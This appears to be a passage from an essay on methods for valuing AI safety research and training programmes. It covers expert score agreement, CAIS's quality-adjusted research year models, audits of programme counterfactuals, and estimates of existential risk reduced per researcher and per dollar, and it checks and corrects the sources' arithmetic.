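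On balance, Sempere took convergence as a "weak and positive signal of accuracy", citing Aumann's agreement theorem. The theorem shows that people who start from the same prior beliefs, reason perfectly and have common knowledge of each other's conclusions cannot disagree. Persistent disagreement therefore means at least one of these conditions has failed. Agreement doesn't show that the conditions hold, because a group will also agree if it defers to its most confident member.

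Sempere suggested a better test: comparing the group's estimates with those of people who hadn't been in the discussion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) did something close to this while building a test of whether AI models can judge research proposals. Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals, all written by an AI model, from 1 to 5. Four people scored each proposal, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. This made it possible to check how often one person's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two people in the other pair, who had talked separately.

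Before the discussions, they matched 53% of the time, and afterwards 49%, when coin flips would give 50%. Agreement rose only for judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence, from 59% to 68%. Those figures come from 76 and 65 comparisons, so the nine-point rise could easily be chance. Averaging the partners' original scores gave 57%, which Baig and colleagues take as a sign that discussion adds something beyond averaging. They may be right, but the samples are again small. If the same happens with grants, much of the agreement a group reaches in an hour will not extend to another group.

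The proposals in *TASTE* were harder to tell apart than Sempere's 15 documents because they all came from the same AI model and several rounds of filtering had already removed the weaker ones. Agreement was much higher when a confident researcher saw a large difference. When that researcher's scores for two proposals on the same question differed by at least two points, the other pair agreed 83% of the time, although there were only 18 such comparisons. This fits the earlier calculation for the March experiment, in which evaluators agree well about large differences and poorly about the small ones that many funding decisions depend on.

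### Exchange rates and second impressions

Disagreement persists in a larger group. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* reports answers from 50 blog readers with experience in AI alignment, especially in grantmaking. The survey's author disqualified another 11, mostly for failing a comprehension question. Respondents valued various goods, including $1 million for a capable grantmaker who shared their values, in units of one extra technical alignment researcher graduating from a programme like MATS, which trains people for AI safety research. The median answer for the $1 million implied that a researcher was worth $125,000, but individual estimates varied widely.

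Commenters worked out other exchange rates from the medians. An academic working on technical AI safety was worth five typical technical researchers, and an AI journalist was worth 1.2. Improving US AI policy by five percentage points was worth 13 such academics, 93 typical policy staff or $8.1 million. One commenter found the $8.1 million figure extremely implausible, given the American government's budget and its power to bind the leading AI companies. Another replied that the best AI think tanks seemed influential and were asking for only $2 million to $5 million. Much of the argument was about what a five-point improvement would be, which the survey's definition didn't settle.

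These rates also call for caution because a ratio of two medians may not match anyone's actual view. Suppose three people value a journalist at 1, 2 and 10 researchers, and a policy worker at 10, 1 and 2 researchers respectively. Both medians are 2, so the exchange rate appears to be one to one, but the three people's own rates are 0.1, 2 and 5 policy workers per journalist.

Some of the disagreement was systematic, however. One reader analysed the raw data and found that answers on policy work and think tanks were correlated, as were answers on outreach and answers on technical research. This suggests that respondents had fairly coherent but differing views about what kind of work matters. Averaging can reduce random error, but if people disagree about whether policy matters more than research, it only produces a figure between their views. Separating respondents by policy and technical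 experience barely changed the results, so the disagreement doesn't seem to come simply from people favouring their own profession.

A staff member at MATS pointed out that the survey author's rounded figure of $100,000 for one researcher was four to five times the actual cost of adding one person to a cohort. This comparison may make the programme look like a better bargain than it is. Another commenter replied that the survey asked about a typical graduate, and the next person admitted may be weaker. That person will also have needed reading, mentoring and other support that somebody else paid for.

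Evaluators' opinions also change over time. An anonymous senior AI safety researcher looked back at 60 junior people they had met before 2021 who already cared about AI safety. The researcher gave each person two scores out of ten, one for how promising they had seemed at the meeting and one for how promising they seemed now. The average change was only 0.05, so the first impressions were about right overall. The standard deviation was 1.37, which is large given that most scores fell between 5 and 8. The two people with the highest current scores had originally seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

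These figures concern people, not papers, and some of the change presumably reflects real improvement by junior researchers. But the researcher was guessing the original scores years later, and hindsight may have pulled those guesses towards the current scores. The true error in first impressions could therefore be larger or smaller than 1.37 suggests. Ordinary peer review can also be erratic. For example, Redwood Research's paper on adversarial training got scores of 3, 5 and 9 from its first reviewers.

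### Agreement without a right answer

If someone's two estimates of the same quantity conflict, the gap puts a lower limit on the error. Leech's answers of 10 and 50,000 differ by a factor of 5,000, so whatever the true ratio is, at least one answer is wrong by a factor of about 71 (the square root of 5,000) or more. Agreement doesn't set an upper limit, because two estimates of 10 could both be wrong by a factor of a million.

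In many fields, results eventually settle disagreements about which research is good. Ruby (2024), in *How do we know that "good research" is good*, calls this direct evaluation. For example, a method for calculating orbits is good if satellites turn up where it predicts. Nobody has yet aligned a superintelligent AI, so nobody can say which research helped. Some alignment research has observable results, such as a technique that changes a model's behaviour, but people can still only predict whether it will help with far more capable systems.

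The remaining method is "eigen-evaluation", in which research counts as good if respected researchers think it is, and researchers earn respect by producing work that others think is good. The name refers to eigenvectors, the mathematics behind Google's PageRank, which ranks a web page highly if other highly ranked pages link to it. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each start with a third of the votes, and in each round they give their votes to the people whose work they admire. Ana divides hers between Ben and Carla, Ben gives his to Carla, and Carla gives hers to Ben. After one round Ben and Carla have half the votes each and Ana has none, and further rounds change nothing. The result depends only on who admires whom, so Ana would end up with no votes even if hers were the only work that could prevent a catastrophe.

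Ruby considers this a reasonable system, perhaps the best available, as long as people contribute their own judgments. It works less well when they mostly defer to each other, which people do more in a fast-growing field because nobody has time to read everything. Newcomers with unusual ideas are also at a disadvantage because they have to persuade people, whereas an unknown inventor could prove that heavier-than-air flight was possible by flying. The same worry applies to Sempere's experiments, since the participants came from one community and may have shared its blind spots.

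A commenter objected that people can reach a consensus without votes or reputations. If a group multiplies 67 by 23 in their heads and some get it wrong, anyone can ask for the working, and a sound argument will convince the rest. Ruby accepted this for arithmetic but doubted it would extend to alignment research. The commenter thought it should, and saw reliance on reputation as a failure of the field. Data from Baig and colleagues, who had an AI model sort 129 disagreements from the discussions by main cause, give each view some support. Misread proposals, confusing text and ignorance of earlier work together caused about 32%, and people can resolve these by checking. Another 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. The largest single group, at 23%, came from different expectations about questions such as how well a technique would generalise or how future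 AI systems would behave. Experiments can settle some of these, but others will have to wait until the systems exist.

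## Counting quality-adjusted research years

People who can't agree on a paper's value can still count researchers and look at what they work on. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) commissioned models that do this for courses, prizes and conference events meant to draw people into AI safety research. The models put a value on research labour but don't estimate how much risk it removes.

### What one QARY contains

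The unit, a quality-adjusted research year (QARY), is a year of full-time work (50 weeks of 40 hours) by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning community. The scientist works now, at peak productivity, on adversarial robustness, which means making models withstand inputs designed to fool them.

The weight of an hour of other work is the number of hours of the reference work an evaluator would trade for it. CAIS counted an hour from a professor as ten hours from a scientist, and an hour from an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of a scientist's hour. Topics also have weights, such as 10 for research on trojans (hidden behaviours planted in a model and set off by a trigger) and 100 for research on power aversion (getting AI systems not to seek power).

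The total for one participant is an integral over a career:

QARYs = s × a × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) r(t) p(t) d(t) q(t) dt

Here s is the person's scientist-equivalence (10 for a professor) and a is their ability relative to the average. The other terms change with t, the number of years since the programme began. Of these, h is the share of a full working year spent on research, r is the topic's weight, p is productivity relative to the person's peak, d is the discount on later research, and q is the chance that the person still works in AI. The modellers calculate this twice, with and without the programme. They sum the difference over all participants to get the benefit, then divide it by the cost in millions of dollars.

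In the simplest example, a programme spends $100,000 on 100 average scientists, who all stay in AI at peak productivity for 60 years, with no discount. The programme raises the average weight of their research from zero to 0.01, either because everyone spends 1% of their time on adversarial robustness or because one person in the hundred switches to it entirely. The gain is 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 QARYs per participant, so the programme produces 60 QARYs, or 600 per $1 million.

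### One contest, four estimates

The Trojan Detection Challenge was a prize contest at a leading machine learning conference. CAIS put its cost at $65,000, including $50,000 in awards. The number of entrants depends on the award each can expect, which falls as more people enter. The modellers solved for both together and got about 200 entrants, with an expected award of about $250 each. At 0.6 QARYs per person, the contest produces 120 QARYs, or 1,800 per $1 million.

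Many of the entrants were engineers, so weighting everyone by role cuts the total to 45 QARYs, or 690 per $1 million. PhD students lose less than engineers at this step because some of them will become scientists or professors. After graduation, the average student counts as 0.67 of a scientist.

The third estimate replaces the gain of 0.01 in topic weight with a specific guess. Before the contest, the scientists, professors and PhD students each have a 50% chance of working on relevant trojan research and a 50% chance of working on something with a weight of 0.1, so their average weight is 5.05. Afterwards, 2% of their research moves to trojans, but half of that 2% was on trojans already, so the average rises to 5.15. This gain is about ten times the one in the simple example. Everyone works on trojans during the contest, but engineers don't change their research afterwards. The estimate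 rises to 360 QARYs, or 5,500 per $1 million. Ability doesn't affect the estimate because the modellers assumed that everyone in the programmes for professionals has average ability.

Finally, the modellers allowed for changes in productivity, for people leaving AI and for the lower value of later research. That leaves 26 QARYs, or 390 per $1 million, about a fourteenth of the previous figure. Most of the fall comes from discounting later research at 20% a year, which makes 60 years of steady work worth about 4.5 years of work today and by itself divides the total by 13. The final 390 is fairly close to the 600 of the simple example, but only because large corrections in opposite directions happened to cancel.

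### From 4.7 to 29,000

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| PhD student on trojans for five years (comparison) | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Scientist on trojans for one year (comparison) | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
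| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Cheaper workshop (hypothetical) | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
| Power aversion prize (hypothetical) | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The most cost-effective programme is about 6,000 times as cost-effective as the least. These numbers need a good deal of caution. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023), which presents the student models, describes most of the inputs as "imputed second-hand following a short moment of thought". The Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day programme with scholarships for high school students, may look worse than it was because the models leave out any benefit outside technical AI safety research. Its organisers were also too busy to discuss the inputs, although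 the modellers tried to make up for this by leaning towards optimism.

The funded scientist's single year of work counts for 84 QARYs because the scientist is ten times as able as average and moves from a topic with a weight of zero to one with a weight of 10. That gives 100 QARYs before small deductions for productivity and for the discount within the year. The PhD student's five years count for only 8.7 QARYs because a student's hour counts for a tenth of a scientist's, students work at about half their peak productivity, and later years count for less.

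Another commenter on *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* could not find the tenfold ability factor in the published code. Every ability setting in the parameter files was 1, and so was the average ability that the code printed for each model. The commenter asked where the factor came from and got no reply. An earlier answer in the same discussion had confirmed that ability and topic each contributed a factor of ten. The published result depends on both, since an average scientist would produce only about 8.4 QARYs in a year on trojans. The factor may therefore be in a part of the code that the commenter didn't check. Without it, the scientist would fall from 170 to 17 QARYs per $1 million, slightly below the summer course.

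The social, an informal gathering at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, ranks first mainly because it was cheap. It cost about $15 per participant, and the modellers counted anyone who stayed for more than about five minutes. Many were professors, so the average attendee counts as 2.2 scientists. Each attendee adds about half a QARY, compared with 84 for the funded scientist, but the scientist costs about 30,000 times as much as an attendee.

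A reader who ran the code reported enough intermediate figures to repeat the calculation by hand. The model has about 310 attendees, equivalent to 680 scientists, and the average weight of their research rises from 0.206 to 0.257. With 60 discounted years counting as 4.5, this gives

680 × 0.051 × 4.5 ≈ 156 QARYs

which is close to the published 150. Nearly all of the 0.051 comes from a single term in the code, which multiplies 0.2 by a topic weight of 100 and divides the result by 400 attendees. Going by how the modellers described their method, the 0.2 is probably an expected number of people. If so, it represents a one-in-five chance that one attendee moves permanently to a topic such as power aversion.

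If the chance is one in fifty instead, the average weight rises by only 0.0065, the benefit falls to about 19 QARYs, and the social produces about 3,700 QARYs per $1 million, roughly the same as the workshop. Watching one social wouldn't be enough to tell which chance is right, because either way the most likely outcome is that nobody moves.

Even if the 29,000 figure is right, a funder could not buy 29,000 QARYs by spending $1 million on socials. The modellers expect a social's benefit to level off much sooner than a workshop's as its budget grows. They also stress that a low score doesn't mean a funder should drop a programme from a portfolio.

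Topic weights can change the results as much as the number of people who switch can. The hypothetical power aversion prize copies the Trojan Detection Challenge but offers $15,000 less in awards and has a topic weight of 100 instead of 10. The benefit rises from 26 QARYs to 490, which is more than the tenfold increase in weight, probably because few entrants would already have been working on power aversion. The weights reflect CAIS's views about which research matters. Someone who thinks trojans are no more relevant than adversarial robustness would divide the Trojan Detection Challenge's score by about ten.

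### The price of waiting

The modellers treat research a year from now as 20% less valuable than research today. They argue that new subfields often grow exponentially at first, so early researchers work on neglected problems and influence many of those who come later. They think mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, might have 20% more researchers if it had begun a year earlier. They consider even a 30% discount plausible, and a high rate would also make sense if advanced AI is coming soon. Others think the most valuable safety work needs more advanced models and better concepts, in which case later research could be worth more.

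The discount rate matters most when comparing students with working researchers. If a student will finish a PhD in eight years, then at a 20% annual discount, six research years at that point are worth one today. If research instead becomes 20% more valuable each year, 0.23 of a year is enough. Relative to work done now, the student's future work is worth 26 times as much under the second assumption as under the first.

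Adjusting for productivity, people leaving AI and time changes the order of the programmes. Before these adjustments, the undergraduate stipends produce 18,000 QARYs per $1 million and the Trojan Detection Challenge produces 5,500. Afterwards, the stipends produce 340 and the challenge 390. The university student group includes PhD students, who start their research sooner than undergraduates. The group ranks first among the student programmes at very high discount rates and ties for last at very low rates.

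The argument from exponential growth seems strongest for people who help found a subfield. A typical participant joins an existing one, and so has less influence on its later size. Growth also slows as a field matures, which suggests the discount rate should fall over time, but the models keep it constant for 60 years. At that rate, a year of research in late 2026 is worth less than half as much as one in mid-2023, when the models appeared.

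The discount can also mislead people who use QARYs in their own estimates. Sam Holton had analysed AI Safety Camp, a part-time online research programme, and tried to compare it with the CAIS results. He assumed a cost of $30,000 per new researcher and ten discounted years of research from each, which gives 333 QARYs per $1 million. Someone replied that with a 20% discount even an endless career is worth only about five discounted years, and that CAIS counts an engineer as a tenth of a scientist. Holton changed the ten years to 4.5, assumed that half of the new researchers would become scientists, ignored the rest, and arrived at about 75. If the new researchers needed three years to enter the field, the figure would halve again.

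### What participants would have done anyway

The benefit in each of these models is counterfactual, so somebody has to guess what participants would have done anyway. For the NeurIPS workshop, CAIS asked people with experience of such events. They expected the workshop to prompt an average of 0.05 extra papers on topics with a weight of 100, 0.25 on topics with a weight of 10, and a few on less relevant topics, alongside about 107 submissions. The 0.05 papers on topics with a weight of 100 therefore account for about half of the workshop's estimated effect on its entrants' research.

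One reader had no strong sense of where such numbers came from or why the people who gave them believed them. The modellers agreed that the process was far from perfect and recommended that future evaluators compare participants' research records before and after a programme with those of a control group.

Three years later, published comparisons of this kind were still missing. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), by an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited what 17 talent programmes had published about their results. None had published a comparison group, a follow-up of rejected applicants or a randomised trial. Those that discussed the counterfactual relied on participants' self-reports. Two programmes reported their survey response rate, and one reported the full cost of each outcome. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses and has raised $35 million,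 reported that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. It did not define such roles or say how many graduates the percentage was based on.

Some evidence may be unpublished. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving had done several detailed investigations of the programme's impact that it had not made public. The audit also prompted ML4Good, a training programme outside the 17, to release an assessment it had previously used in a funding application. The assessment includes a response rate and a cost per outcome, and ML4Good intends to follow a comparison group for its next cohort.

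As Thomas-Walters explains, a graduate's new job adds to the field only if the graduate would not have found such a job anyway and the employer would not have hired someone equally good. If either condition fails, the programme has mostly moved people around. A comparison of applicants would test only the first condition, and none of the 17 programmes had published anything on whom employers would have hired instead. A QARY model that credits a programme with a graduate's whole research career assumes that both conditions hold.

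In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 people (46%) responded. MATS reported that 78% of respondents had a publication that "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This is hard to turn into a counterfactual estimate because MATS pooled the two answers. If everyone in that 78% meant a 20% chance that the paper would not exist, the programme would be responsible for about 16% of the respondents' publications. If everyone meant 70%, it would be responsible for about 55%. People who didn't respond may also have benefited less.

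Kidd replied to the audit that MATS mainly tries to speed up people's entry into AI safety careers. In the survey, 10% of alumni thought MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. The value of this acceleration depends on the research discount. At 20% a year, bringing a paper forward by six months is worth about 11% of the paper's value, so one paper that would never otherwise have existed is worth as much as speeding up about nine by six months. Entering a career earlier can bring other benefits, such as more time to train others, but an evaluator needs to know which of these effects a programme had before giving it credit.

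Thomas-Walters also notes that about 30% of alumni in the MATS survey would have taken part without any stipend, and people this committed would probably have gone into alignment research anyway. That worry is reasonable, but they might have done worse research on their own. When MATS asked participants in its winter 2023–24 programme what they might have done instead, 24% mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% the same with a mentor, and 21% working at a technology company outside alignment. Respondents could choose several options, and their answers don't show how much a mentor improves the work.

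Better evidence might come from applicants who narrowly missed a place. Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above an admission cutoff with people just below it. Selection scores are noisy, so applicants a few points apart should be about equally promising, and a jump in later success at the cutoff would be evidence that the programme caused it. The main measure of success would be full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision. Programmes already have the scores, and researchers could find most career and publication records online, but they would need the applicants' consent or a documented legal basis before using the data. Many cohorts are too small to study alone (LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people and ARENA 30), so several programmes would probably have to pool their data.

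MATS already has some of the data such a study would need. Its paper *Do application features predict post-program publications?* links application data to a publication tracker with 584 entries, but only for people the programme admitted. The linked data can help predict which fellows will publish, but estimating how much the programme helped them would require the same records for rejected applicants. Before summer 2026, each research stream reviewed its own applicants, so earlier cohorts may not have a single admissions cutoff to study.

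A commenter with experience selecting applicants for ML4Good doubted that a near-miss study would measure the most important effect, because it would compare the fifteenth applicant with the sixteenth. The commenter roughly estimated that the top three participants in a cohort of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined. Another commenter also raised the problem of heavy tails, and Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without the programme, so the programme's effect may be greatest near the cutoff.

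That doesn't fully answer the objection. Suppose the best participant would have produced 100 QARYs anyway and the programme raises this by 5%. The last person admitted produces 2 QARYs and would otherwise have produced none. The programme adds 5 QARYs through the first person and 2 through the second, but a near-miss study would detect only the 2. That estimate would help a funder decide whether to pay for a larger cohort, but it could badly understate the value of the whole programme.

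Randomly admitting some of the best applicants would also measure the program's effect on them. Kidd objected that MATS's mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and that a weaker match would waste their time. The most important results also take 6 to 18 months to appear. These are real drawbacks of an experiment, but a retrospective near-miss study would avoid most of them because it wouldn't change who gets in.

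### Minutes of video instead of years of research

Manifund has tried a similar method on publicity. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch and Austin (2025) measured "quality-adjusted viewer-minutes" per dollar. They multiplied a video's views by its length and the share of it that people watched, then by weights for the audience's importance, how well the message came across and how closely it matched the evaluator's values. They hope to compare research and policy work eventually, but started with videos because the data were easiest to get and technical research is harder to assess. Good channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar, while a dollar spent paying people the average global income to watch would buy about 10 unadjusted minutes.

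Viewing figures are much easier to observe than research careers, but they still led to a large dispute. Trazzi, whose TikTok channel had scored 18 per dollar, corrected the viewing and cost figures and got 389. Abramovitch welcomed data corrections but defended the original cost, which was about three times Trazzi's because it included unpaid work. The difference in cost explains only a small part of the twentyfold gap between the scores.

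Other readers questioned whether value is proportional to time. Jeff Kaufman would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long video, although the hour-long video would produce more viewer-minutes. Abramovitch was unsure about that choice, but would prefer the hour-long video if it reached 5 or 6 million people. When Dickens ranked the channels by views per dollar, without quality weights, Trazzi's TikTok channel came first.

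Trazzi later argued for counting what viewers do. A video by the YouTube channel Siliconversations asked people to email their political representatives about AI risk and led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views. Trazzi believes another channel's video, made with the same campaign group, produced far fewer emails from 1.4 million views.

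## Estimating risk reduction per person and per dollar

Estimators have tried two ways to directly estimate how much the work changes the probability of a catastrophe, which research years and viewer-minutes don't show. The bottom-up method multiplies the probabilities of the steps between a single project and its impact. The top-down method takes a guess at what the whole field achieves and divides it among the people in the field.

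### Multiplying the steps on one path

Sempere added a bottom-up example to the write-up of the 2022 grants experiment. It concerns GovAI, the research group that had received the Oxford grant. Sempere guessed that there was a 12% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across the board, before 2030. If so, there was a 30% chance that someone would build it in Britain, and in that case a 90% chance that the builder would be the AI company DeepMind. GovAI's work would then raise the chance of things going well from 50% to 55%. The reduction in risk is

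0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.00162

or 16.2 basis points. Sempere reported 0.081%, or 8.1 basis points, which is exactly half. The likeliest explanation is that Sempere also multiplied by the 50% starting chance, although the five-point gain already accounts for it. With the extra factor, the sum describes a rise from 50% to only 52.5%.

The five-point gain is the weakest input. It rests mostly on Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder, having become DeepMind's head of long-term strategy and governance. Sempere called this way of estimating "very crude" and could imagine a better figure anywhere from under 0.5 points to more than 5. DeepMind might also have hired Dafoe, or someone with similar views, if GovAI had never existed. On the other hand, like any bottom-up estimate, the model covers only the paths its author thought of, and it includes no benefit from GovAI if AGI arrives after 2030 or if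 anyone but DeepMind builds it.

Sempere then replaced the single numbers with ranges: 1 to 30% for AGI before 2030, 10 to 50% for Britain, 80 to 100% for DeepMind and 0.1 to 10 percentage points for GovAI's effect. The published result is 0.52%, or 52 basis points, which seems to have a misplaced decimal point. The means of the four ranges, after cutting off any values above 100%, are about 9%, 25%, 89% and 2.6 percentage points, and their product is 0.052%. A few lines later the estimate appears as 0.72%, without explanation, and Sempere multiplies this by a price of $100 million to $1 billion per basis point to value GovAI's work at $7.2 billion to $72 billion.

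Sempere noted that the estimate with ranges was about six times higher than the first estimate. With the arithmetic corrected, it is about a third of the first, mainly because Sempere had become more pessimistic about GovAI's effect. The conclusion that GovAI was an outstanding opportunity would still hold, since 5.2 basis points at the same prices would be worth $520 million to $5.2 billion, and the 2018 grant was for $429,770.

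These slips were easy to make because no one knows roughly what the right answer should be. An engineer would notice if a calculation called for ten times the usual amount of steel in a bridge. Sempere noticed the sixfold gap, but reasoned that estimates like these should be expected to vary by about an order of magnitude. That is fair, but anyone who accepts that much variation will also miss a misplaced decimal point. The method does let readers find the mistakes, because Sempere wrote down every input.

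Bottom-up estimates also have no built-in limit on their total. If 100 organisations each claimed to have reduced risk by 16 basis points, their claims would add up to 16 percentage points, and no one could tell from any single calculation that the total was too high.

### Dividing up what the field achieves

Sempere has since come to prefer the top-down method for valuing technical research. The argument appears in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (2026), which Sempere wrote for the charity evaluator SoGive a few years before posting it on a public forum. Valuing one researcher from the bottom up would mean multiplying the chance that the research agenda is sound by the chance that it makes the difference between catastrophe and safety. The result would be too small for anyone to have intuitions about, whereas the effect of the whole field is large enough to think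 about.

Suppose the field has cut existential risk by 0.2 percentage points, or 20 basis points, and that this took 2,000 people five years at $100,000 a year each. The total cost is $1 billion, or $50 million per basis point. Sempere used ranges instead: a reduction of 0.01 to 2 percentage points, 300 to 10,000 people, $70,000 to $150,000 a year, and 3 to 7 years per person. The median cost is $26.7 million per basis point, with a range from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion.

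The mean cost in the same model is about $94 billion per basis point, because the model includes some cases in which the field achieved almost nothing and the cost per basis point is extremely high. A funder with a fixed budget who wants to reduce as much risk as possible in expectation should instead average the risk reduced per dollar. That average is 0.136 basis points per $1 million, or $7.4 million per basis point. The same model therefore gives a cost per basis point of $7.4 million, $26.7 million or $94 billion, depending on which average is used.

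SoGive added a note disagreeing with several of the inputs. It suspected that the field had reduced risk by more than Sempere thought, and had done so with fewer people and shorter careers, all of which would lower the estimated cost of reducing risk. But it also suspected that each person cost more, which would raise it.

The top-down method can be used to check the GovAI example. Sempere's upper figure for the whole AI safety community is 200 basis points. GovAI alone would account for more than a third of that at 72 basis points, but less than 3% at the corrected 5.2.

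### The 351st researcher

Dividing the total risk reduction by the number of researchers gives the average effect per researcher, but a funder deciding whether to pay for one more needs to know the effect of adding that person. If earlier researchers have already taken the most promising problems, the next one will achieve less than the average.

A simple model from 2023 tries to measure this marginal effect in microdooms. It assumes that the field has 350 people, that a field of 100,000 would lower existential risk by 20 percentage points, and that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the field's size. This formula fits the description:

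risk reduced by n people = 20 points × ln(n + 1) / ln(100,001)

The 351st person adds 20 × ln(352/351) / ln(100,001), or 0.00494 percentage points. That is 49 microdooms, which matches the published figure.

With logarithmic returns, every doubling of the field reduces risk by the same amount, here about 1.2 percentage points. The effect of one more person is therefore inversely proportional to the number already working. If the field has 2,000 people, the next one averts 8.7 microdooms instead of 49, though the person, the work and the danger are the same.

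The formula also implies that the first 350 people have cut risk by 10.2 percentage points, or 291 microdooms each. The average researcher therefore looks about six times as valuable as the next one, so under this model, using the average to argue for hiring one more person would overstate the case sixfold. But the model implies that the very first researcher cut risk by 1.2 percentage points, or 12,000 microdooms, which is hard to believe. A field probably needs some minimum number of people before it achieves much, and a logarithmic curve leaves that out.

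A linear version assumes that each new person contributes equally, which avoids the steep start. If growing from 350 to 10,000 people would cut risk by 10 percentage points, each new person averts about 10 microdooms.

Another version assumes a heavy tail, with 10% of people responsible for 90% of the impact. The 350 people have together cut risk by 10 percentage points, so the mean is 286 microdooms each. But the median person averts only 31, and even someone at the 90th percentile averts 269, slightly less than the mean. The 90% assumption implies that the top 35 people average about 2,600. Someone choosing a career with no idea where they would fall in this distribution can reasonably use the mean. A funder who has read an applicant's work should know more than that, and for most applicants the mean will be far too high. The 286 is also an average over existing researchers, so it isn't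 comparable with the 49 from the logarithmic model. One sign of this is that the 286 doesn't depend on how large the field ought to be.

It is also unclear which field size to use. If other funders will expand the field to 20,000 people regardless, a researcher hired today may in effect be the 20,001st, who averts only 0.87 microdooms in the logarithmic model. Using the larger total treats early and late work as interchangeable, whereas the Center for AI Safety's models discount later research by 20% a year. Someone who applies such a discount would put more weight on today's smaller field.

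### From a career to a paper

To estimate the value of a single paper, suppose that a researcher works for ten years, costs $200,000 a year including overheads, and finishes two papers a year. In a field of 2,000 researchers, that career costs $2 million and averts 8.7 microdooms, so each of the 20 papers costs $100,000 and averts about 0.43 microdooms. Averting one basis point of risk (100 microdooms) would take about 230 such papers and cost $23 million.

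The figure per paper is an average, and probably a poor guide to any actual paper. If two of the 20 papers account for 90% of the value, they avert about 3.9 microdooms each and the other 18 avert about 0.05 each. The cost per basis point stays at $23 million however the value is spread, as long as the funder pays for the whole career. Doubling the number of papers would also leave that cost unchanged, but would halve the average value per paper. The top-down method is therefore much more useful for deciding whether to fund research than for judging which papers were good. To value a particular paper, an evaluator would still have to compare it with the researcher's others, using ratios like those in the pairwise experiments.

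### A forecast entered as 0.75%

Hazem Hasan (2026) built a more detailed version as a calculator in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* Hasan, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, was deciding between AI safety research and starting a business to earn money for charity. Hasan aimed to use sceptical assumptions so that the result would be a lower bound.

Hasan's estimate starts with a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe and assumes that each doubling of the field's cumulative research cuts that risk by 5% of its current level. Hasan expected to graduate in 2029 and work for 3.6 years before AGI arrived in 2033. A new researcher counts as 0.3 of an average researcher for the first two years and 0.7 for the next two, so the career amounts to 1.7 research years, out of about 15,000 for the field. Hasan also assumed that only 30% of this work would add to what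 the field would have done anyway, because someone else might have filled the job.

Adding 1.7 years to 15,000 is about 0.016% of a doubling. The career therefore averts

0.0075 × 0.05 × 0.00016 × 0.30 ≈ 0.000000018

or 0.018 microdooms. This is about 2,700 times less than the 49 microdooms of the 2023 model. Hasan multiplied the effect by the number of people at stake, including future generations, and by the cost of saving a life through GiveWell's charities, and concluded that the career was worth $13.6 million in donations.

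The arithmetic is hard to reproduce. Hasan's stated inputs, with 90 billion people at stake and $4,000 a life, give about $6.6 million, or half the published total. In a comment, Hasan mentions 7% per doubling instead of 5%, and the write-up derives an adjusted price of $5,400 a life. Those two figures bring the result to about $12.5 million, so the spreadsheet may have used them. Hasan also reports that lowering the 5% to 3% cuts the equivalent annual donation from $5.1 million to $1 million. The donation should fall only to about $3 million, since the answer is almost exactly proportional to this input.

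The largest error was in the first input. Hasan had attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record. In May 2026 a member of the group pointed out that its published estimate was 25%, and that 0.75% was lower than even its most optimistic member's forecast. The calculator also cited a nonexistent January 2026 AGI forecast from the group. Hasan had used an AI model, Claude, to find sources and probably hadn't checked the number.

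Replacing 0.75% with 25% and keeping everything else the same raises the result 33-fold, to 0.61 microdooms or about $450 million. Hasan left the article as it was, with a warning that other numbers were probably wrong too, and now endorses it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. The Samotsvety member thought that most of the other inputs looked about right and that the post "basically still holds up". Its conclusion does hold up, because the error happened to make the estimate more cautious, but an equally large error in the other direction would have been just as hard to spot from the result.

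The correction also removes most of the disagreement with the 2023 model. A 5% cut in a 25% risk is 1.25 percentage points per doubling, almost the same as the 1.2 points implied by the logarithmic formula. A 14-fold gap remains between Hasan's 0.61 microdooms and the 8.7 for a field of 2,000 people, because Hasan applies a 70% discount for replaceability and compares a short junior career with 15,000 research years instead of one person with 2,000 people.

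The table puts these results in dollars, at $200,000 a year for ten years in the 2023 model and for 3.6 years in Hasan's.

| Model | Microdooms per added career | Cost of a basis point |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 model, field of 350 | 49 | $4 million |
| 2023 model, field of 2,000 | 8.7 | $23 million |
| Hasan, with a 25% risk | 0.61 | $120 million |
| Hasan, with a 0.75% risk | 0.018 | $3.9 billion |

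### What a basis point is worth paying for

A funder needs a price to compare these costs with. Sempere applied one to GovAI that came from Linch Zhang. In *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off...* (2021), Zhang asked other forum readers what they would pay for a basis point. He was comfortable funding work that reliably bought one for about $100 million, and would go to about $300 million for an urgent opportunity. He leaned weakly against funding at $1 billion, although he thought research and seed money might be worthwhile, and he was opposed at prices well above $10 billion.

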